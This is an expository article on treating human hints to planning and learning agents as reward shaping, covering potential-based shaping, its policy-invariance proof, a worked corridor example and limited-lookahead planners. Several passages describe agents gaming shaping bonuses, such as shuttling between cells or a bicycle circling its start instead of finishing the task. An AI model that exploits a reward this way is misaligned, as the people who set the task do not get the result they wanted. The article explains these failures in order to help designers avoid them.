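# Human hints and feedback during planning, treated as reward shaping

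## Planning, reward and the ways a person can give a hint

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. The designer adds extra reward to the reward that defines the task, hoping the agent will reach good behaviour sooner. The extra reward may come from a formula the designer wrote in advance, or from a person who watches the agent and offers a hint, such as praise, a suggested move or a correction.

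In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (Papallas and Dogar, 2019), an operator gives hints to a robot reaching for a green object on a crowded shelf. The robot has to push other objects out of its way, and to plan a push its software must simulate how everything nearby will slide and collide. On their own, planners of this kind took tens of seconds or minutes, and they often failed on difficult shelves. The operator clicks on an object and then on the spot where it should go. The planner works out how to push it there, the robot does so, and the operator sees the new arrangement and can click again. Once she clicks on the green object, the planner tries to reach it directly. If that is her first click, the system runs as an ordinary planner would. With a little of this help, the robot succeeded more often and planned faster, though a single operator, who already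 knew the system, gave all the hints.

In that system, a click becomes a temporary goal. A designer could instead leave the goal alone and give the planner extra reward for getting the object to the spot. That reward might help the robot find a good plan for reaching the green object, or it might change which plan comes out best, so that the robot tidies the shelf instead.

### States, actions and values

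Researchers usually write a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each one shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

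return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while at γ = 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, can show most of what matters about hints. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right. Moving left from cell 0 leaves it there. Entering cell 4 earns +1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The +1 is the task reward, which defines the agent's goal before anyone adds a hint.

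An agent that moves straight to the right receives its +1 on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Taking a step left and a step back along the way reduces this to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without discounting, every policy that eventually reaches the goal has a return of 1, so arriving sooner doesn't increase the agent's return. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point with a navigation task that gives a reward of +1 at the end.

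Two functions record how good things are under a given policy. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

For the policy that always moves right, the corridor gives these numbers:

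| Cell | V | Q of moving right | Q of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

Moving right has the higher Q in every cell, so always moving right is the best policy.

### One reward for planning and for learning

Planning means computing a policy from a model of the world, T and R, without taking a step in it. Value iteration is the textbook method. It starts with every value at 0 and sweeps repeatedly through the states, replacing each V(s) with the largest value over actions a of R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′). In the corridor, the first sweep sets V(3) to 1, the next sets V(2) to 0.9, and after four sweeps the values in the table are complete.

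Learning means improving a policy from experience, with no model to consult. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent makes a real move from s to s′, receives reward r, and nudges its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a small step size and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. With all estimates at 0 the agent in the corridor has nothing to go on and wanders at random. It needs 20 moves on average to stumble into cell 4, and that first success alters only its estimate for moving right from cell 3. In a corridor 100 moves long, the same random walk would take 10,100 moves on average. This is why people want to give hints at all: when reward is far away, an agent can spend most of its effort finding out that it exists.

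Value iteration and Q-learning both work the +1 backwards from the goal, and both optimize only the reward defined by R, so changing R changes what they plan or learn. Knox and Stone (2014) relied on this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where they fitted a predictive model to a trainer's key presses and used it as the reward function. An algorithm can plan with such a reward if it has the transition function, or learn from it otherwise.

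Few real problems are small enough to sweep state by state. For larger problems, a planner uses lookahead, building a tree of possible futures from the present state to a limited depth. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, an agent driving a simulated car out of a valley searched up to three moves ahead. It scored each path by adding the discounted reward along the way to a learned value for the last state reached. This value, called a leaf evaluation, stands in for everything beyond the end of the search. Without it, a planner looking three moves ahead from cell 0 gets a total of zero for every path and has no basis for choosing between left and right.

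Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures instead of listing them all. *NetGAP* (2023), a paper on designing networked platforms, describes the four steps in each round. The algorithm moves down the existing tree, balancing branches that have produced good results against ones it has hardly tried. It adds a new node, plays on at random from there (the rollout), and passes the resulting reward back up through every node on the path. As a result, the tree grows unevenly, and *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) notes that most of the effort goes into the parts that look promising so far. A hint that changes which parts look promising can therefore change which futures the planner examines.

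### What a hint can contain

Several surveys classify the ways people instruct agents. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, define advice as anything a teacher communicates without carrying out the task, which excludes demonstrations. They separate general advice, which a person can give before the agent starts, from advice that makes sense only in a particular state, and they divide the second kind into guidance about future actions and feedback on past ones. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions of feedback, covering the person and the interface as well as the algorithm. A coarser classification by content is enough to decide whether a hint should become reward.

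Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how good a past or proposed action is. In *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Planning with Non-Contextual Bandit Feedback* (2020), people respond to a robot's trajectories with complaints or satisfaction ratings, without giving reasons, and the planner looks for the trajectory that satisfies them most. Action advice specifies what to do. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot that learns to clean a table while a trainer speaks and gestures. The software merges the two signals into one recommended action. A correction that names the right action after a wrong one provides much the same information as action advice, but it comes after the mistake.

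A person can also point to a promising state or subgoal and leave the route to the agent, as the operator did with the shelf. A hint can also constrain which solutions are acceptable. In *Human-guided synthesis planning via prompting* (Westerlund, Saigiridharan and Genheden, 2025), chemists mark which bonds in a molecule must stay intact while a program plans how to make it. A hint can go further and change the goal. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person pushes a moving robot off its path. The software uses the push to update the weights in the cost function that the robot's planner minimises, and the planner then computes a new trajectory.

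Real hints do not always fit these categories. Najar and Chetouani report that people who can give only praise or blame also use it to indicate what the agent should do next, and that performance improved significantly when experimenters gave them a separate channel for guidance. Hints in conversation are even harder to sort, because one reply can mix a complaint with a correction and a new request. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains language-model agents partly on users' replies. A second model checks whether a reply contains anything that would have improved the agent's previous response and, if so, writes a hint of one to three sentences.

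Bignold and colleagues distinguish planned assistance from interactive assistance. A person supplies planned assistance, such as the chemists' constraints, all at once at a fixed time. Interactive assistance, such as the operator's clicks, can arrive at any moment. If an interactive hint becomes reward, the reward function changes while the agent is still working out how to act under the old one.

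### Where a hint can enter

The content of a hint does not settle what a designer does with it. Najar and Chetouani list four places where advice can enter: the reward, the value function, the policy and the final decision. Bignold and colleagues add the agent's internal settings, such as its step size, and the environment itself, which a designer can make easier for a while. A planner also has a search to guide and a goal that someone may revise. The same piece of advice, "go right in cell 2", becomes something different at each point:

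| Entry point | What "go right in cell 2" turns into |
|---|---|
| Reward | Every move right from cell 2 earns an extra 0.5 |
| Value estimate | The stored estimate of Q(2, right) goes up by 0.5 |
| Action choice | In cell 2 the agent moves right, whatever its estimates |
| Search | The planner simulates more futures that go right from cell 2 |
| Goal | The software infers from the advice what the person wants and rewrites the task reward |

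Bignold and colleagues describe Sophie's Kitchen, an experiment in which a person gives hints by changing a simulated agent's reward. The agent earns reward for baking a cake, and an observer can change that reward by drawing a green bar for approval or a red one for disapproval, with the bar's length setting the amount. The agent then maximises R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the original reward and Rʰ is the observer's contribution. Extra reward provably leaves the best policies unchanged if it takes a form called potential-based shaping, but nothing in Sophie's Kitchen requires the observer's bars to take that form.

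Najar and Chetouani describe a system that adjusted action values using if-then rules written by people. Whenever a rule applied, the program raised or lowered the value of the relevant action by a constant. A designer can instead leave the stored values unchanged and use the advice only when the agent chooses an action. Methods that change which actions the agent chooses, but not the reward, are called policy shaping, after *Policy Shaping* by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues. The term is not used consistently, though. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "policy shaping" both for the whole family of methods, including reward shaping, and for one member of that family.

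Some schemes let a person give a hint in two ways at once. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move and sends it a penalty at least as bad as the lava's. The agent stays where it was and cannot tell whether the penalty came from the person or the world.

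Westerlund and colleagues put a chemist's hints into a tree search that breaks a target molecule down, step by step, into ingredients that can be bought. The search rejects any reaction that would break a bond that must stay intact. The chemist can also mark bonds to break, and each route gets a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when it breaks more of them early. The search weighs this score alongside its usual preference for short routes from available ingredients. Combined with a language model that proposes reactions at the marked bonds, the scored search found routes meeting the constraints for 75.57% of targets, against 54.80% for the standard search. The constraints in that test came from known synthesis routes, so they were probably better hints than a chemist facing a new molecule could give. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) replaces numerical scores with comparisons,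 running several rollouts per round and using judgements of which of two went better.

A person pushing a robot aside is the clearest example of a hint that changes the goal, since the push replaces part of what the planner was minimising. Adding a bonus to the old objective would not capture that change.

A hint given as reward spreads further than one given through the other entry points. A planner carries an extra reward in cell 2 back to cells 1 and 0, just as it carries back the +1 from cell 4, so one hint can change what the agent does in places the person never mentioned. An instruction that the agent obeys in cell 2 affects the other cells only through what the agent experiences afterwards. Spreading a hint this way is useful when people have little time to give advice. According to *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026),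 most methods that combine live advice with deep learning still apply a hint to the current state and then discard it. However, a mistaken or badly scaled reward spreads to other cells just as easily.

### Maximising the reward and doing what the person wanted

Knox and Stone distinguish two measures of success. The learning objective is the return that the agent tries to maximise, computed from whatever reward it receives. The task objective is what the person wanted done. Knox and Stone found many cases in which an agent did very well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective.

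How to measure the task objective depends on where the reward comes from. In the corridor, the task reward exists independently of any hint, so one can count the +1 and ignore whatever a person added. In Knox and Stone's experiments, the trainer's feedback was the only reward the agent received, so strictly speaking the trainers were defining the agent's objective rather than shaping an existing reward. To measure success, the experimenters told the trainers what to teach and, in a grid-world task, counted the steps the agent took to reach the goal.

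The bonus of 0.5 for moving right from cell 2 shows how the two measures can differ. A person who offers it presumably wants the agent to reach cell 4. Starting from cell 2, an agent that takes the bonus once and continues to cell 4 earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 0.5 every second move, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. A better planner is more likely to find this second policy, under which the agent never reaches cell 4.

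## When added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus for good behaviour can make an agent repeat the behaviour and never finish the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their account of the first experiments, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. It received a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it.

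The corridor from the previous section has the same problem if every move right earns a bonus of 1. An agent that walks straight to cell 4 earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44 in bonuses and 0.73 for the goal, a total of about 4.17. An agent that steps right and left between cells 0 and 1 forever earns 1 every second move, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. The best policy under this reward is to walk to cell 3 and then move back and forth between cells 3 and 2, never reaching the goal, for a return of about 6.16.

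With a smaller bonus, less than about 0.27 for each move right, walking to the goal remains the best policy here. But that threshold depends on the size of the goal's reward and on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.02. Someone praising an agent is unlikely to know the threshold.

The same problem occurs with modern algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on small grid mazes with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In one condition, the agent received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2.0, while the reward for the task itself was never more than 1. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

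### The theorem and its proof

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how much. The designer first gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

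F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, adding the shaping reward F to the task reward provably leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

The proof needs only addition. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The extra reward it collects, discounted in the usual way, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

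The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so does every other term in the middle. Two terms survive:

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0 along with γᴺ, assuming γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is also 0. In both cases the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the same.

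The argument applies to every policy, good or bad, so shaping preserves their whole ranking. Klassen derives the same result from the equation that defines action values. Under any policy, shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. The ranking stays the same even if the potential is wrong, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it builds potentials using a model that interprets images and text.

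In the corridor, a natural potential is the cell's own number, Φ(i) = i, with Φ = 0 at the goal. The extra rewards are then:

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| 1 → 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| 3 → 4 (goal) | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |

On the direct walk, the extra rewards come to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0, so the agent still earns 0.729, as it did without shaping. Stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 and back earns 0.9 and then loses 0.9 × 1, so the loop totals 0 however often the agent repeats it. Walking to the goal is therefore again the best policy.

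The added reward around a loop does not always sum to exactly zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the general formula (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) for a loop of L moves that starts and ends in s. A round trip from cell 2 to cell 3 and back therefore adds −0.38. If the potentials are negative, each round trip adds a small positive reward. This does not recreate the bicycle problem, because even endless repetition adds up only to −Φ(s), the same amount that the agent would collect on any other path from s.

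### Whether any other bonus is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, then there is some task, with its own dynamics and reward, in which adding it changes the best policy. It may still be harmless in other tasks. For example, a bonus of 0.2 for moving right is not potential-based, but it leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged. The designer has to know how the corridor works to be sure of this. Potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe without such knowledge.

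Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by writing the planning problem as a linear program whose variables count how often the agent takes each action in each state. With potential-based shaping, the program's constraints cancel every term from the added reward that depends on those variables. Other forms of shaping leave such terms in place, so a designer who wants to keep the best policy unchanged has to tune the added reward to the transition probabilities.

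Dropping γ from the formula breaks the guarantee. With F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent in cell 3 of the corridor can move left for −1, move right for +1, and repeat this forever for a discounted total of about −0.53. Entering the goal is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent turns back.

### Where the episode ends

The proof relied on the potential being zero at the end of the episode, and Grześ shows what can happen when it isn't. In the example, an agent can finish in either of two goals. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts one move away from both, in a state with potential 0, it earns 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. At γ = 0.9, these rewards are 900 and 109, so the best policy is now to enter the first goal, even though its task reward is 0. This happens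 because the episode ends before the agent can make another move, which would have cancelled the potential.

A nonzero goal potential can change the best policy even when there is only one goal. If the corridor's goal had a potential of −2, the direct walk from cell 0 would be worth 0.729 − 0.9⁴ × 2 ≈ −0.58, so an agent would do better by never finishing, which is worth 0. Grześ finds one exception. When there is no discounting and every episode ends in a goal, all the goals can share any constant potential without changing the best policy.

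Sources disagree about what the potential should be when an episode runs out of time. Grześ requires it to be zero wherever a training run stops, even if the same state has its ordinary potential in other runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at their limit of 324 moves and accept an error of at most 4% of the largest potential. The right choice probably depends on whether running out of time ends the task. If it does, nothing follows and the potential should be zero. If the limit is only a convenience, and the algorithm estimates what would have happened next, the ordinary potential is consistent with that estimate. A planner that stops its search after a few moves must make a similar choice at every leaf.

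Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also mislead an agent early in training. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes has a line of lava across it with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. Their potentials are negative until the episode ends, so the jump to zero gives the agent a positive reward for dying. Halfway along the route, under a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into lava earns about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards still cancel, so the lava is never the best choice. But the agent has to learn this, and early in training the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in the lava.

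### Shaping as a first guess

For some learners, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards in addition to the task reward, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with its estimate for every action in state s raised by the potential Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

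The first move in the corridor, from cell 0 to cell 1, shows why. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives a shaping reward of 0.9, so its estimate for the move is wrong by 0.9. The other learner receives no reward, but it already values cell 1 at 1, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from one move away, so its estimate is also wrong by 0.9.

The second learner's estimates stay higher by Φ(s), which is the same amount for every action in that state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values works the same way for both learners. Wiewiora points out that this includes nearly all the rules in common use, such as taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally.

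A hint given as a potential is thus a first guess at each state's value, which the agent can overwrite with experience. This is another reason to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, where no reward remains and the correct value is known to be zero.

Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose agent keeps its estimates in a table might as well set the initial values instead of changing the reward. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry to set for each state. The equivalence between shaping and initialization also assumes that both learners see the same sequence of events, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict. If the potential changes during training, the equivalence no longer holds, although shaping can still leave the best policy unchanged.

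### Potentials for actions

People often want to recommend an action, and a potential that depends only on the state cannot do this directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the theorem in 2003 to potentials that depend on both state and action, an approach that Abel and colleagues list under the name potential-based advice. In the forward-looking version, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

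where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel as before, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Shaping now lowers the value of each action by that action's own potential, so it can change their order. To undo this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions.

If the agent doesn't add the potential back when choosing actions, shaping can reverse the advice. Suppose a person says "go right in cell 2", and the designer sets Φ(2, right) = 0.5 and every other potential to 0. In the original task, moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729. After shaping, the agent learns values of 0.4 for right and 0.729 for left, so it goes left if it acts on those values alone. Adding back the 0.5 restores the original order. It also lets the advice work from the start, because an agent whose estimates are all zero will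 already prefer to go right in cell 2.

In the previous section, the same 0.5, given as a flat bonus, made shuttling between cells 2 and 3 forever worth 2.63. Here, shuttling from cell 2 is worth −0.5, and walking to the goal is worth 0.4.

### How fast the agent learns

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering the agent away from the parts of the task it needs to explore.

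In principle, the ideal potential is the best achievable value of each state, V*. With this potential, every correct move in the corridor earns exactly 0 and every mistake earns less, so the agent can judge a move by its immediate reward. Nobody has V* before solving the task, but an approximation may be enough. For a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used minus that number as the potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They estimated the length of the whole trip and scaled it by the share of the five stages still to go, much as a person might mark progress through a list of subgoals.

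Even using the optimal value function V* as the potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid, varying only the initial estimates. The agent learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, but failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them, possibly several times. If they start too low, the first action the agent tries looks better than the alternatives, so the agent tends to keep choosing it.

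The size of the potential matters for a related reason. Müller and Kudenko show that if the initial estimates are 0 and only the goal gives a reward, potentials should stay below the goal's reward. In the corridor, Φ(i) = i breaks this rule. Entering the goal from cell 3 gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent's first success lowers its estimate of the move that reached the goal. With Φ(i) = i/4, the same move gives +0.25, and each earlier step to the right also gives a small positive reward. The best policy is the same in both cases, but only the smaller potential raises the agent's estimate of the final move the first time it reaches the goal.

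Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for every move by b, except moves that end the episode. A designer can choose b to cancel a mismatch between the initial estimates and the rewards the agent routinely receives. They tested this on a grid where only reaching the goal earned a reward, with initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

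The shift worked less reliably on a grid where every step gave a reward of −1. It lowers the potentials there by about 20, so the agent earns about +20 whenever an episode ends, even if time runs out in the wrong place. Some runs learned very quickly, but others kept returning to a spot where time had once run out.

Results with neural networks were similar. In the Mountain Car task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. A shift of b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. Of the other shifts they tried, only b = 0 let the agent solve the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, shifts of zero or below helped, and positive shifts ruined performance.

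A potential can also discourage small improvements. If the corridor were longer and kept Φ(i) = i, a step right from cell i would earn 0.9(i + 1) − i = 0.9 − 0.1i. This falls to 0 at cell 9, and from cell 10 onwards the agent receives a penalty for each step in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each improvement raises it enough to outweigh the discount.

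A potential must also take account of obstacles. In the lava maze, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on straight-line distance to the goal with potentials based on the shortest walkable route, for agents that could see only a small area around them. The shortest-route potential sped up learning, while the straight-line potential was no better than no shaping. In a second maze, with a wall in place of the lava, some agents with the narrower view got stuck in loops under the shortest-route potential and never learned. A possible cause was the small bonus that negative potentials give for standing still, but shifting the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty did not fix the problem, and the cause remains unknown. They tested only two mazes, but they ran each condition ten times and registered their plan in advance. Their potentials came from formulas, as Müller and Kudenko's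 did, and a person's guesses would probably be less consistent.

### Whether the task reward was right

Policy invariance keeps the best policy under the task reward unchanged, whether or not that reward describes what people want. *medR* (2026), a paper on learning medical treatment policies from existing data, notes that the guarantee assumes the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. Its own base reward records only whether the patient dies, which leaves out much of what matters during treatment. The paper still uses potentials to track the patient's health, but it treats them as part of designing the reward.

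A potential is a suitable way to use the hint "cell 2 is good" if the person means that the cell lies on the way to the goal. But no potential, however high, will make the agent spend time in cell 2 if that is what the person wants. The agent gains the extra reward when it enters the cell and loses it when it leaves, so once it has learned the task, it walks straight through to cell 4.

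## Why the same hint can still change what a limited planner does

Policy invariance concerns the best policy, which a planner finds only if it looks far enough ahead. Most planners are too limited to do this. They look only some steps ahead, or sample only some of the possible futures, and pick the best plan among those they have examined. A potential can change which plan they pick, for better or worse, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

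Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, worked out what a potential does to a planner that stops after H moves. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_H, the shaping rewards cancel just as they do in the proof of policy invariance, which leaves:

shaped return = task return over H moves + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

An unlimited agent can ignore the term γᴴΦ(s_H), but a planner that stops at H cannot. The term −Φ(s₀) doesn't affect the choice between plans because they all start in s₀. The planner therefore ranks its plans as if it had no shaping reward and added γᴴL(s_H) at the end of each path, with L = Φ. This added term is a leaf evaluation, which chess programs have used since Claude Shannon described it in 1950. The result is Lemma 1 in the paper. It also works in reverse, so a designer can turn any leaf evaluation into a potential-based reward.

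A person who tells a planner that a state is promising has thus supplied a leaf evaluation, however the designer enters it. This also settles the previous section's question about what potential a leaf should have. The potential should be zero if the episode ends there, but if the planner has only stopped searching, the leaf should keep its ordinary potential. Setting that potential to zero would add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every plan, so the hint would not affect which plan the planner chooses.

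Sorg and colleagues point out that two ways of scoring plans can rank them identically and still lead an approximate algorithm to different choices. This does not happen with the algorithms they study, because at each point in the search, shaping shifts the estimates of all available actions by the same amount, so the algorithm makes the same comparisons. Their lemma builds on *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth et al., 2008), which adapted shaping to agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it.

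### The corridor with a short lookahead

Suppose the agent in cell 0 of the corridor looks two moves ahead. The goal is four moves away, so without a hint every plan scores zero. With Φ(i) = i and zero at the goal, the scores are:

| Plan | Last cell | Score without a hint | Score with Φ(i) = i |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 2 | 0 | 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 |
| left, right | 1 | 0 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |
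| right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now correctly goes right, but at cell 3 the same potential keeps it from entering the goal. Entering the goal is worth 1, while stepping left and back is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so an agent that replans after every move never enters it. To prefer the goal from cell 3, the agent would need to look at least 11 moves ahead.

Dividing the potential by 4 solves the problem. Stepping left and back is then worth about 0.61, and two moves of lookahead are enough to take the agent from cell 0 to the goal. Müller and Kudenko's advice to keep potentials below the goal's reward concerned how fast a Q-learner learns, but for a limited planner, the size of the potential can decide whether the agent ever completes the task.

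A hint can also be wrong. Suppose someone gives cell 0 a potential of 5 and every other cell a potential of 0. A plan that ends in cell 0 after H moves scores 5 × 0.9ᴴ, and walking to the goal scores 0.729. At H = 18, ending in cell 0 scores 0.750, so the planner chooses to end where it started. At H = 19, ending there scores 0.675, so the planner heads for the goal. If an agent replans after every move and goes left when plans tie, it never leaves cell 0 with 18 moves of lookahead but walks straight to the goal with 19.

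Leaving cell 0 gives a shaping reward of −5 at once, while staying gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per move. Over an endless stay, the discounted rewards also add up to −5, which is why the hint cannot mislead an unlimited planner. A planner that looks 18 moves ahead counts only −4.25 for staying.

How far ahead a planner must look to overcome a bad hint depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, it would have to look 164 moves ahead to overcome the same mistake, and without discounting no finite lookahead would be enough. Learning algorithms also often stop their calculations at a finite horizon, and *On The Sample Efficiency Of Abstractions And Potential-based Reward Shaping* (2024) analyses the bias this causes when they use potentials.

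### What a leaf evaluation cannot correct

If a planner examines every possible future up to its horizon, its only error is ignoring the rewards that come afterwards. The ideal leaf evaluation is V*, the best achievable value of each state, because it accounts for those later rewards, and no other change to the reward can do better.

Practical planners also make errors nearer the start of their plans. Sorg and colleagues examined two such planners. One of them, Sparse Sampling, simulates each action only C times at each point in its tree, so its estimates vary by chance and are too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 but their estimates are +0.1 and −0.1, the planner uses the higher estimate, 0.1, as the value of that point. Both errors build up as the tree gets deeper.

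The other planner is UCT, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates N paths from the present state, and at each step it picks the action with the highest value of

average return so far + c√(ln n(s) / n(s, a))

where n counts how often the search has visited the state or tried the action, and c sets how much it favours neglected actions. The early paths contain many bad moves, and their returns stay in the average. A good first move can look poor because the simulated agent blundered three moves later. Sorg and colleagues call this search control bias.

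A leaf evaluation adds a number only at the end of a path, so it is poorly suited to correcting errors that arise along the way. An unrestricted reward can add one at every step, and Sorg and colleagues prove that this makes it strictly more expressive. They consider two paths of equal length that have the same start state, end state and task reward, but pass through different states in between. An unrestricted reward can favour one of these paths, while any potential adds the same amount to both.

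In the corridor, "right, right, left" and "left, left, right" both lead from cell 0 to cell 1. A penalty for bumping into the wall at cell 0 distinguishes the two plans, but no potential can. Similarly, if a person wants a robot to pass an obstacle on the left, a potential cannot encode that preference when the routes on either side are equally long and meet again before the lookahead ends.

This suggests using two reward functions, one that defines what the designer wants and another for the agent to plan with. Sorg and colleagues define the optimal reward as the one that produces the most of what the designer wants when a particular agent plans with it. The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. For an agent with no limits, the task reward is already good enough.

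### Tests in mazes and Othello

To compare the two approaches, Sorg and colleagues generated random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start, and falling into a pit sent it back with no reward. In the version for Sparse Sampling, the agent had a 20% chance of slipping sideways on each move.

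A program learned the extra rewards as the agent acted. It started from the task reward and adjusted the reward used for planning in whatever direction increased the task reward collected. In one condition, it could set a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. In another, it could adjust only a potential, which by the lemma amounts to learning a leaf evaluation. The experiment also included the exact V* and leaf evaluations learned by SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning.

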